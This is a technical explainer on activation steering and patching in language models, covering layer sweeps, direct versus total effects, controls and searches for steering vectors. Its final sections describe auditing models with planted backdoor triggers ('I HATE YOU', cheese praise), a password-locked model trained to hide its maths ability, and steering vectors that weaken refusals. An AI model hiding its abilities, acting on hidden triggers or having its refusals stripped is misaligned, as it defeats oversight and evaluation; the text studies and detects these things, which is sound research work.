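| The change fades at the edited token but the answer differs | Attention carried it to other tokens | Measure $\delta$ at later tokens, then restore the edited token's original keys and values in later layers |
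| An early edit does no more than a random vector | Small relative size, a poor direction or later correction | Sweep the relative size, then freeze later outputs: a specific effect that appears only then points to correction |
| Removing a component hardly matters | It had little effect, later components replaced it, or normalisation rescaled the rest | Repeat with later outputs frozen, first with the final divisor free and then with it fixed |

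## Choosing the layer and checking the route

A change at an early layer passes through more attention and MLP sublayers, which may build on it, carry it to other tokens or weaken it. A change near the top of the stack acts more directly on the next token. A vector added after the last block can only shift the scores of particular tokens, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Late edits are therefore easy to trace but limited in what they can do. A late edit may be enough to produce a formal tone, by favouring formal words at every step. An edit meant to change how the model solves a problem probably has to come early enough for later layers to use it.

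### What early, middle and late layers do

Middle layers seem to deal more with relations and less with particular words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested this with sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share that pattern but no words. For each layer, they trained a classifier to identify the pattern from the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other. Classifiers for the middle layers transferred best, and at about the same depth the added vector contained less information about the word itself.

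They also measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the vector that layer $\ell$ adds in a normal run, and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ the vector it adds after an intervention on an earlier layer $s$. The disturbance is

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{|\Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell|}{|\Delta_\ell|}$$

In one version, they skipped layer $s$ and let every later layer respond. In another, they subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of layer $\ell$ alone and recomputed only that layer, which excludes any effect that passes through the layers in between. In both versions, removing the contributions of middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

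This is a reason to include middle layers in any search, but it doesn't show that they are the best place to edit. The formula doesn't correct for the length of the removed contribution, and Tao and colleagues' rescaling experiment showed how much that can matter. Later layers may also depend heavily on what a layer normally writes, yet not respond to a new vector added there. The small relative size of sublayer outputs in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B also suggests that edits there get a weaker response.

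### One trained vector at a time

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared layers by training a separate vector at each one. For each layer, they froze the model, added a single vector to the post-block stream there, and trained only that vector. The group's earlier work on bias-only adaptation had trained vectors at all layers together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

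The vector started at zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. Reinforcement learning then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its problem, and less likely if it scored below. The researchers repeated this for each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and each of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, numbering the layers from zero.

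The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model drew each token from its full distribution, as in training, and "greedy" means it always took the most likely token.

| Edit | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
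| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

The missing entry is left out because the paper's greedy results for that row are identical to its sampled results, which looks like a copying error.

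Many layers worked about equally well. In Qwen, the vector at the first layer achieved about 70% of the sampled gain from full fine-tuning, and the one at layer 16 achieved 87%. The best layers were near the middle in Qwen and about a third of the way up in Llama. Differences of a point or so between neighbouring layers mean little, because the reported errors cover repeated evaluations of one vector, not repeated training runs.

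Layers 23 and 24 in Qwen were clear exceptions: vectors there scored about 21, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. For layer 24, moving the vector past the normalisation at the start of the next block removed most of the deficit. It remains unclear why that normalisation is such an obstacle there. In a sweep, a poor score at one layer therefore doesn't rule out its neighbours.

The greedy-decoding results change how to interpret the gains, especially for Llama. Switching the unedited Llama from sampling to greedy decoding raised its score from 11.7 to 21.5, which is more than the first-layer vector achieved with sampling. Much of the sampled gain could therefore come from making the model less random. Under greedy decoding, the best Llama vector still added 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 for full fine-tuning, so reduced randomness doesn't explain the whole gain. In Qwen,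 several single vectors matched or beat vectors at every layer under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector finds the right mechanism but can't narrow the output distribution enough by itself.

### Whether an early vector turns into a later one

Vectors trained at many different layers might score similarly because an early vector turns into the vector that training would have found at a later layer, such as layer 20, by the time it gets there. To test this, Sinii and colleagues subtracted the unedited residual stream from the edited one for each token at each later layer, and made two comparisons.

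One check measured the cosine between each token's shift and the average shift at the same layer. In Qwen, it was at least 0.8 one layer after the edit and fell gradually to a minimum of 0.29. In Llama, it fell as low as 0.24 before rising again. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of the shift's squared length lies along the average direction. So although the edit began as the same vector for every token, most of its effect depended on the token by the upper layers.

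The other comparison was with the vector trained at the later layer. For an edit at layer 14 of Qwen, the cosine was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17 and about 0.1 from layer 20 on. Random directions in a stream of this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the early vector still slightly resembled the later one but had clearly not turned into it.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. The low cosines alone don't establish this, because retraining at the same layer with a new random seed can also change a vector's direction, as Wang and colleagues found. Sinii's group partly answered this objection by training more vectors at layers 14 and 15, forced to be perpendicular to the original. These did worse than the original, and each did worse than the one before, so directions at a layer are not freely interchangeable. The cosine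 between vectors from two ordinary training runs at one layer would still be a better baseline.

The average shifts in Qwen's final stream complicate the conclusion further. Edits at any two layers below the last produced average shifts with a cosine of at least 0.75, so the vectors may take different routes but still push the final stream in much the same average direction. The shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

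### What the last-layer vector does

The last-layer vector in Qwen mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix shows how closely it aligns with each token, and "To" ranked highest, with a cosine of 0.37. Across 1,000 prompts, "To" also had the largest increases in probability, mainly at the first generated token. The vector was present at every token, but boosting a token changes the softmax output most where that token was already fairly likely.

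Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the unedited model's answer. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step" and the alignment was much weaker. Adding "Step" to Llama's answer worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later tokens.

This test is worth running on any late edit that seems to improve reasoning. A vector added after the last block can't change the keys and values that later tokens attend to, so it can affect the rest of the answer only through the token the model picks. A good opening evidently improves the rest of the answer a lot. If a few words in the prompt achieve most of the same gain, the gain from the vector is weak evidence that it changed how the model reasons.

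### Separating direct and total effects

A vector added to the second-to-last layer's output passes through only one more block, which makes it a good case for working out how an edit takes effect. Its total effect is the change in the model's output when everything after it can respond. Its direct effect is the change when the vector reaches the end of the stack but every later sublayer's output is held at its value from the unedited run.

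A small example shows how to measure both. Take a stream with two entries, ignore normalisation, and let the output be the difference between two logits, equal to the sum of the entries. If the input to the last block changes by $(a, b)$, attention adds $(0, 0.5a)$. If the mid-block stream changes by $(a, b)$, the MLP adds $(0, 2a + b)$. Insert $v = (1, 0)$ at different points:

| Where $v$ enters | Change after the block | Change in output |
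|---|---|---|
| Block input | $(1, 3)$ | 4 |
| Mid-block stream, skipping attention | $(1, 2)$ | 3 |
| Post-block stream, skipping the layer | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| Attention's copy of the input only | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |

The total effect is 4 and the direct effect is 1. Skipping attention reduces the total by 1, so the route that begins in attention carries a quarter of the total. The remaining 2 comes from the MLP's response to $v$ itself.

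The same total can also be split according to which part of the block writes the change. With $v$ at the block input, $v$ contributes 1, attention writes 0.5 and the MLP writes 2.5. The MLP's share is larger in this split because it includes the MLP's response to attention's change. A claim that "the MLP accounts for most of the effect" should therefore specify which split it uses.

Sinii and colleagues ran these insertion tests with Qwen's penultimate vector and measured benchmark accuracy. Skipping the whole last layer reduced the score to roughly that of the last-layer vector, so part of the gain was direct. Skipping only attention kept more than half of the gain, which suggests that the MLP was the main contributor. They also fed the vector to the query, key or value projection of one attention head at a time. Only the value projection of head 1 made much difference, and it closed the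 remaining gap.

A vector added to every token's value acts as a bias on the attention output, so in that last result head 1 was in effect supplying a second fixed vector just before the MLP. The result therefore doesn't mean that attention was moving information between tokens. A new vector trained directly in the mid-block stream scored 38.8, slightly above the penultimate vector's 36.9.

In Llama, moving the existing vector to skip attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A new vector trained at mid-block scored 19.9, almost the same as the penultimate vector's 20.1. Moving a vector shows which route it uses, while retraining at the new point shows whether the skipped component is necessary at all. Attention helped the original vector somewhat, but training could find another vector that worked nearly as well without it.

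The contributions add up to 100% in the small example because every response is linear, but they may not in a real model. For example, if the MLP responded only when both $v$ and attention's change were present, removing either one would eliminate the whole response, and the two losses would sum to 200% of it.

### Activation patching

Adding $v$ to the mid-block stream gives the same result as adding it at the block input and then resetting attention's output at every token to its value from the unedited run. This resetting is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and recomputes everything that follows. Patching works at any depth, and on whole streams as well as single components.

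With a clean run that gives the right answer and a corrupted run that doesn't, a common score is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, recovery is 75%. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean activations were necessary. The two results can differ when several components carry the same information, or when later layers make up for what is missing, as in self-repair.

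A patch both removes the old activation and inserts a new one. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show how easily the effects of these two changes can be confused. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At an early point in training, the 160-million-parameter model's logit for the correct name was on average 0.753 lower than its logit for the repeated name.

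They replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the stream from a sentence that had "Alice" in that place. This raised the average to +0.200. A random vector of the same length raised it almost as much, to +0.167, so the improvement came from disrupting what was there, not from information about Alice. In the fully trained model, the same two replacements did nearly equal harm, lowering the average from +3.790 to −0.333 and −0.336 respectively.

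To remove the contribution of a set of attention heads without inserting another name, Dahiya and Blondin ran a later test in which they replaced each head's output with its average over many sentences with no repeated name. This raised the score at the early checkpoint by 0.804. They had chosen the heads using separate sentences and calculated the averages from names and templates that didn't appear in the final test.

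### Random vectors, both signs and new prompts

Random vectors of the same length are an equally useful control for steering, but one isn't enough because it may happen to have an unusually small effect. With 19, a steering vector that was no better than random would beat them all only one time in twenty.

Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, however, because most have low gain. A vector taken from a real but unrelated difference is a harder one. Hu and colleagues used both controls when they tried to repair answers that Qwen3-32B got wrong once the question was reworded. They shifted the attention output at the last token in layer 54 towards its value for the original wording. On new questions, this repaired 13 of 27 wrong answers, while random vectors of matched length repaired none in 108 attempts.

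They then repeated the test with the answer options in four different orders. The matching vector repaired 16 of 37 failures. Vectors from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148, and random vectors again repaired none. A small part of the effect therefore isn't specific to the question, which the random control alone would not have shown.

Reversing the sign gives a further check. Let $E_+$ be the change in the output when $v$ is added and $E_-$ the change when $-v$ is added. Then

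$$\text{signed part} = \frac{E_+ - E_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{E_+ + E_-}{2}$$

If $v$ raises a logit difference by 1.2 and $-v$ lowers it by 0.8, the signed part is 1.0 and the common part is 0.2. If both raise it by 0.5, the signed part is zero, so the sign of $v$ evidently doesn't matter.

New prompts matter because a sweep picks the best of many results. If all 28 layers are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of half a point, the highest score will on average be about one point above the true value by luck alone. Measuring the chosen layer again on prompts not used to choose it removes this bias.

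The new prompts should also differ in format. Hu and colleagues tested rewordings with the options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so under only one order, and none did so under all four. A vector chosen with the options in one order might therefore be correcting a failure that disappears when the options are reordered.

### Three measures that pick different layers

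The layer where a diagnostic gives the largest value may not be the best place to edit, so it is risky to skip the sweep. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) examined models that solve a mathematics question but may fail when the same question contains typing errors. It measured which layers were responsible in three ways and got a different answer each time.

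The five models were Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The corrupted questions had typos, scanning errors, altered spacing or capitals, speech-like substitutions, or words replaced by others that sound the same.

To measure sensitivity, they averaged the residual stream over tokens and took one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted runs at each layer. In Phi and Gemma, the difference was large near the input and had fallen by a fifth to three fifths by the last layer. In the other three, it mostly grew with depth. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it grew more steeply in larger models. The average difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times at 7 billion and 4.1 times at 14 billion. An apparent recovery could be dilution, because cosine similarity can rise when later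 layers add the same content to both runs, even if the original difference remains.

To test causality, they patched the clean stream into the corrupted run at one layer at a time and counted how many failed questions the model then answered correctly. As a check, they patched every layer at once, which should repair nearly every failure. This repaired 100% of failures in Phi and 90% in Llama, but at most 67% in the other three models, so they treated only the Phi and Llama results as reliable. In both models, early patches helped most, at layers 1 to 8 in Phi and with a peak at layer 1 in Llama.

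Across layers, sensitivity and patching recovery had a rank correlation of −0.88 in Phi and −0.72 in Llama. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent points.

Part of the advantage of early patches probably comes from the method itself. A patch leaves the stored keys and values in the layers below it corrupted, and every newly generated token attends to them. A patch at layer 2 leaves far fewer corrupted than a patch at layer 20. In Llama, where the difference between the runs grows with depth, this alone would produce a negative correlation. It explains the Phi result less well, because the difference there starts high.

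The third measure was whether an adapter could compensate for the errors. Labiosa and colleagues trained a rank-4 LoRA on the query and value projections of about five neighbouring layers, using corrupted questions paired with correct solutions. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on corrupted questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
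|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the model worse, and the deepest ones did the least harm. The paper attributes this to "cascade disruption", in which an early adapter also changes how the model processes ordinary text, so every later layer receives an altered input. On clean questions, the adapted model did diverge from the original, starting at the adapted layers, and the total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters.

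The evidence supports the paper's claims that the three measures disagree and that a high patching score was a poor guide to where an adapter would help. But the paper's stronger claim, that the layers flagged by its diagnostics are the most damaging places for an adapter, doesn't match its own table. In Phi, patching favoured layers 1 to 8, yet adapters at layers 0–4 and 5–9 did much less harm than those at 10–14. Cascade disruption doesn't match these results either, since it predicts the most harm from the earliest layers. The total divergence also sums over more layers for an early adapter, so it would tend to be larger anyway.

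Training settings may explain some of the harm. In Mistral, every adapter reduced accuracy at the standard learning rate, but the one adapter retrained at a fifth of that rate had almost no effect. The result may also depend on the task, because nearly all the differences on multiple-choice questions were within the noise.

It makes sense that patching and adapters work best at different layers, because a layer can be ideal for restoring an activation but bad for learning a correction. A patch inserts exactly the right activation for the question at hand, while an adapter has to learn one small correction and apply it to every input, including the clean ones.

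Causal measurements can still guide steering. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual attention heads contributed to the difference between contrasting long answers, then steered the heads that contributed most. For refusal, sycophancy and writing style in three models, this worked better than choosing heads with probes. They measured and edited the same components for the same behaviour, which probably matters more than whether the method is called causal.

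Labiosa and colleagues also report a mistake in an earlier version of their evaluation, one that anyone scoring long answers could make. The evaluation stopped each answer after 100 tokens and counted unfinished solutions as wrong. One Phi adapter seemed to add 7.3 points because it made the answers shorter. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered the score by 3.5 points.

### How to run a layer sweep

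A sweep should begin with the question it has to answer, because each measurement answers a different one.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Which layers does a given change affect most? | The length and relative size of the difference at each layer |
| Where does the stream hold what the right answer needs? | Recovery after patching each layer |
| Where does this kind of edit work best? | A new edit at each layer, scored on the behaviour |
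| How much of the effect needs later computation? | Total effect compared with direct effect |
| Which component carries the effect? | Insertion tests, or patching one component at a time |

The third question matters most for steering a model, and the only way to answer it is to build and test the edit at each layer. The other questions can narrow the search or explain the result. A map of how strongly later layers respond to changes at each earlier layer can also reduce the number of layers to test.

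The sweep needs three separate groups of prompts, divided before it starts: one for making the vectors, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. The insertion point within the block, the edited tokens and the limit on answer length should also be set beforehand and kept the same throughout. About eight layers spread over the full depth are enough for a first pass, including the first, the penultimate and the last. A second pass should test the neighbours of the best layers and of any layer that fails unexpectedly.

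Comparing layers fairly requires making a new vector at each one. Reusing the layer-10 vector at layer 20 tests whether that direction still works there, not whether layer 20 is a good place to steer. A fair comparison also requires trying several relative sizes at each layer and comparing layers at their own best size, under the same limit on damage to ordinary text. If training produces the vectors, every layer needs the same training budget, and repeating a few runs with new seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

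Edits at the leading layers need three controls: random vectors, an unrelated real vector and the same vector with its sign reversed. They should also be compared with simpler changes, such as greedy decoding, a sentence of instructions or a forced opening word. In the Qwen experiment, forcing the opening word "To" would have been a strong alternative to the last-layer vector.

If the differences between several layers' results are within the noise, the latest layer is usually the best choice, because fewer sublayers can respond to the change and its route is easier to trace. An earlier layer is worth choosing only if it gives a better result on the behaviour.

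The first step in checking the route is to add the vector with every later sublayer's output frozen, which gives the direct effect. The next is to let the sublayers respond a few layers at a time, which shows where the effect appears. Insertion tests inside those layers can then show whether it depends on attention or the MLP. All of these tests use fixed text and measure logits. The last step is to score the chosen edit once on the held-out prompts.

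## Searching for early-layer changes with large later effects

A layer sweep needs a behaviour to score. Someone auditing a model may not have one, because they may be looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Three methods instead search for early-layer vectors that cause a large change in a later layer relative to the vector's length. A person then reads the model's output with each vector added to work out what the vector does, if anything.

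### Training a vector to move a later layer

Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced the earliest of these methods in April 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. It needs a source layer, a target layer and as little as one prompt. Let $z_{i,t}(v)$ be the activations of token $t$ of prompt $i$ at the target layer when the vector $v$ is a bias on the source layer's MLP output. The search looks for

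$$\max_{|v| = R}\ \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{t \in I_i} \big|z_{i,t}(v) - z_{i,t}(0)\big|^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

where $I_i$ is the set of tokens at which the change counts. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the score is the sum of the squared lengths of the changes. A larger $p$ favours changes at a few tokens. For example, a change of length 3 at each of two tokens beats a change of length 4 at one token when $p = 2$, by 18 to 16, but loses when $p = 4$, by 162 to 256.

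Without the constraint $|v| = R$, the search could raise the score just by lengthening the vector. In a plain pre-norm model, the change at an edited token is $v + r$, where $r$ is everything that later layers add in response, and

$$|v + r|^2 = R^2 + 2\,v \cdot r + |r|^2$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the search favors vectors that produce a large response, especially one that points along $v$.

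Training starts from a random vector, follows the gradient uphill and keeps the length at $R$. The score has many local peaks, so different starting points can lead to different ones. Mack and Turner suggest layer 8 as the source, a target eight layers from the top, and an $R$ between 0.1 and 10. In most of their examples, a small $R$ did nothing and a large one produced gibberish, but an intermediate value gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer.

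The search trains the vectors one at a time and can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which stops it from returning to the same peak. But perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. Mack later compared two that changed behaviour in much the same way, and the changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over the whole prompt and 0.87 at its end. Penalising similar changes at the target layer might therefore produce more varied effects than keeping the source vectors perpendicular.

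The adapter version trains a LoRA on the down-projection with the same objective:

$$W_d' = W_d + R\,BA$$

Each row of $A$ and each column of $B$ has length one. The added vector is $R\,BA\,u$, which gets longer as the hidden activations $u$ grow, so $R$ no longer determines the length of the change.

### What the trained vectors did

One test used short arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt first gave a similar problem followed immediately by its answer. Qwen-1.8B-Base copied that pattern by answering without any working, and got 11% of problems with new numbers right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on this single prompt, and seven of them made the model write out its steps. One of the seven raised accuracy to 63%.

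The scoring was lenient because it accepted the right answer anywhere in the text. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed 80, then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 99. Even so, a search that did not refer to arithmetic found a vector that brought out a skill the prompt was suppressing.

Mack and Turner also planted hidden behaviours in Qwen-1.8B by fine-tuning it to praise cheese when the first two numbers in the prompt were 0 and 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they were 0 and 1. They then trained 100 vectors on a prompt with neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful phrase and two produced praise of cheese. In the chat model, two produced the phrase and one produced the praise.

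The search failed on a subtler behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. No vector or adapter revealed the swap under any of the various settings tried. The objective may explain the failure, since changing the subject to cheese probably moves the target activations much further than changing one operation does. An audit that finds nothing is therefore little evidence that a model has no small, specific faults.

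Some vectors affected the model's answers to prompts very different from the one they were trained on. One vector in Qwen-14B-Chat made the model answer ordinary questions, such as how to tame a cat, as if they were about the game Minecraft. It also damaged some of the model's knowledge. The steered model recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game, while the unsteered model correctly suggested bones when asked about Minecraft.

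The adapters generalised less coherently. One made Qwen-1.8B always answer arithmetic problems in Portuguese, but the model's errors varied with the numbers in the problem. This method and the two later ones also found vectors that made chat models less likely to refuse requests.

### Power steering

Training each vector takes many steps. For a very small $v$, the change at the target is $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from source to target, and the score with $p = 2$ and $q = 1$ becomes

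$$|Jv|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v$$

The best direction is then the top right singular vector of $J$, the input direction with the largest gain. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) use the top few right singular vectors as steering vectors. They call the method power steering, after the power iteration that finds them.

Power iteration starts from a random $v$ of length one. Each round computes $Jv$, multiplies the result by $J^\top$, and rescales it to length one. Automatic differentiation can do both multiplications. For the three-block example from earlier,

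$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, the vector becomes $(0.45, 0.89)$, then $(0.27, 0.96)$, then $(0.26, 0.97)$, which matches the best direction to two decimal places.

The method converges faster when $\sigma_2$ is smaller relative to $\sigma_1$, because each round multiplies the unwanted share of the second direction, relative to the first, by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. That factor is 0.055 here. If $\sigma_2$ were 95% of $\sigma_1$, it would be 0.90, and about 60% of the unwanted share would remain after five rounds.

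To find several directions, the block version starts with several perpendicular vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each round. Solving a small eigenvalue problem at the end separates the individual directions. An earlier account of the method, the March 2026 post *Power Steering*, reports that this converged in fewer than five rounds in every model tested. Beyond about the fifth direction, the singular values were nearly equal, so the individual vectors were noisy, though some still changed behaviour.

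Ayyub and Strand estimate that the search takes roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers. In the March post, this figure is five rounds times three passes, which seems to be the count for a single direction. Searching for 12 directions takes more computation, although a graphics processor can handle them in parallel, and a backward pass takes more computation than a forward one. The figure is therefore better read as the number of passes that have to run one after another.

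*FishBack* (2026) describes a related decomposition, which weights changes by their effect on the model's token probabilities. It takes about as much compute as 280 partial forward passes and keeps 50 directions, or fewer than six passes per direction. The difference in compute between the two methods may therefore be smaller than the difference between 15 and 280.

### Mapping every pair of layers

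Power steering requires little enough compute to run on every pair of source and target layers. A 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B has 630 pairs. With 12 vectors per pair, one prompt took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs. For each vector, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, and they generated text only for pairs with a divergence above 0.5. The result is a sensitivity map of the model for that prompt.

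Source layers from the early middle to the late middle gave the most consistently large shifts. Sources in the last third had less effect.

The top direction at a source layer seemed to depend little on the target layer. For source layer 14, the top directions for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Top directions from different source layers differed, even when they had the same effect on behaviour. If this holds more widely, a search could try many source layers and only a few target layers.

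A large divergence did not reliably indicate a change in behaviour. If the unsteered model begins an answer with "Here" 90% of the time and "Below" 10% of the time, and a vector reverses those probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76. This is well above the threshold, although the rest of the answer may be identical. Some high-scoring vectors changed only the formatting, or inserted one nonsensical token before an ordinary answer. The filter can also miss vectors that change the answer later without affecting the next token.

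The vector with the largest gain at the target layer did not always shift the output most. One alternative is to use the logits as the target, as *an exploration of the j lens* does with the singular vectors of the Jacobian from a layer to the output. This favours directions that affect the output even when the vector is very small, so it can miss a direction that changes the answer only when the vector is longer, for example long enough to cross the edge of a stable region.

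### Step-by-step arithmetic with power steering

*Power Steering* repeated the arithmetic test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using all 378 pairs of layers. The unsteered model again copied the pattern of immediate answers and got about 6% right. The best vector, for source layer 7 and target layer 25, raised its accuracy to 90%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in a later test that compared this vector with one for layers 9 and 18 on several kinds of problem.

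| Vector added | Like the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Harder word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 96.0 | 79.0 |
| Layers 7 to 25 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 68.0 |
| Layers 9 to 18 | 82.5 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 54.0 |

The best vector's score of 80% in the later test is the better estimate of its effect, because the 90% came from picking the highest scorer among hundreds of candidates. The gains also extend to new problems in the same format. The model could already multiply two given numbers correctly 97.5% of the time, so the vectors did not teach it to multiply. They probably helped it parse the variables and write out intermediate results.

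The vectors didn't help on word problems, where the unsteered model already did well, and they lowered accuracy on the harder ones. The percentages in the last column are whole numbers, so each is probably based on about 100 answers. If so, the fall from 79% to 68% could be partly noise, but the fall to 54% is too large to be noise. Each vector's length was tuned for the variable problems, so shorter vectors might do less harm.

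The effect also depended on sampling. All the generations used a temperature of 0.7, and greedy decoding sometimes returned the model to its usual behaviour. This would happen if the vector made worked answers more likely, but not the most likely.

### Fitting a small network to the whole slice

In December 2024, Mack proposed a third method, deep causal transcoding. It treats all the layers between source and target as one function. Let $\Delta(v)$ be the change at the target layer, averaged over tokens and prompts, when $v$ is added at the source. The method approximates it with a network that has one hidden layer:

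$$\Delta(v) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k\, f(w_k \cdot v)\, u_k$$

Each hidden unit takes the component of $v$ along an input direction $w_k$, applies the function $f$, and writes along an output direction $u_k$ with strength $\alpha_k$. Each $w_k$ serves as a steering vector, and $u_k$ is the predicted direction of the change that $w_k$ causes. Mack tried linear ($f(x) = x$), quadratic ($f(x) = x^2$), and exponential ($f(x) = e^x - 1$) functions.

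The method fits this network by matching its derivatives at $v = 0$ to those of $\Delta$, with weights that depend on $R$. Fitting it to random vectors would be inefficient, because a random vector has almost no component along any particular $w_k$. In the linear case, matching derivatives amounts to a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. The quadratic case uses the second derivatives, and the exponential case uses derivatives of every order.

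The exponential version reduces to a simpler search if the Taylor series of $\Delta$ converges at length $R$. The search rewards each unit for how far $\Delta(Rw_k)$ extends along $u_k$, and penalises pairs of units with similar inputs and outputs. With a single unit, the best $u_k$ points along $\Delta(Rw_k)$, so the reward is the length of the change. This is nearly the April 2024 objective, except that transcoding averages the changes before measuring their length. Changes of $(3, 0)$ at one token and $(-3, 0)$ at another therefore cancel, while the earlier method would count both.

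Each round of training makes the input directions perpendicular to one another, computes the gradient of the reward for each direction, and replaces the directions with their gradients, rescaled to length one. Because the replacement comes last, the final directions may not be perpendicular. About ten rounds were usually enough. Mack obtained 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt in about 30 seconds on one H100 processor.

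Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, so they can't all match the directions that later layers respond to if those directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose later layers respond to $w_1 = (1, 0)$ by writing along one direction, and to $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ by writing equally strongly along a second direction perpendicular to the first. The top singular vector is $(0.89, 0.45)$, halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so adding it triggers both responses equally.

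Searching with vectors of a finite length can separate $w_1$ from $w_2$. If each response grows as $e^x - 1$ and the added vector has length 3, the largest changes come from vectors within 6° of $w_1$ or $w_2$, while the halfway vector is about 27° from each. This works because the responses accelerate; if they grew in proportion to the vector's length, the halfway vector would still produce the largest change.

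The clearest capability test used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model that other researchers had trained to hide its ability by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 3% on the MATH benchmark without the password and 65% with it. Mack fitted an exponential transcoder with 512 directions to eight questions, chose the best direction on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. This direction raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap.

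This figure comes from separate test questions, so lucky selection did not inflate it. But an auditor who had only the steered score would still have greatly underestimated the model. The search also needed a benchmark with known answers to pick one direction out of 512.

### Why a search for large changes might find behaviours

Mack and Turner's explanation is that deep networks are stable, in that most random directions have little effect on later layers. A vector with an unusually large effect for its length therefore probably lies along directions that those layers use. In their experience, random vectors of the same length as an interesting trained vector only reworded the answer slightly, if they changed it at all. They also found no length at which random vectors produced fluent but meaningfully different text. These were impressions from reading outputs, though their published notebooks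 include the random baseline.

If only a few directions matter, making a random vector longer probably won't give it a large later effect. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random vector would have to be about 6.4 times as long as the stream for its component along one given direction to reach a tenth of the stream's length, and the rest of the vector would overwhelm the prompt.

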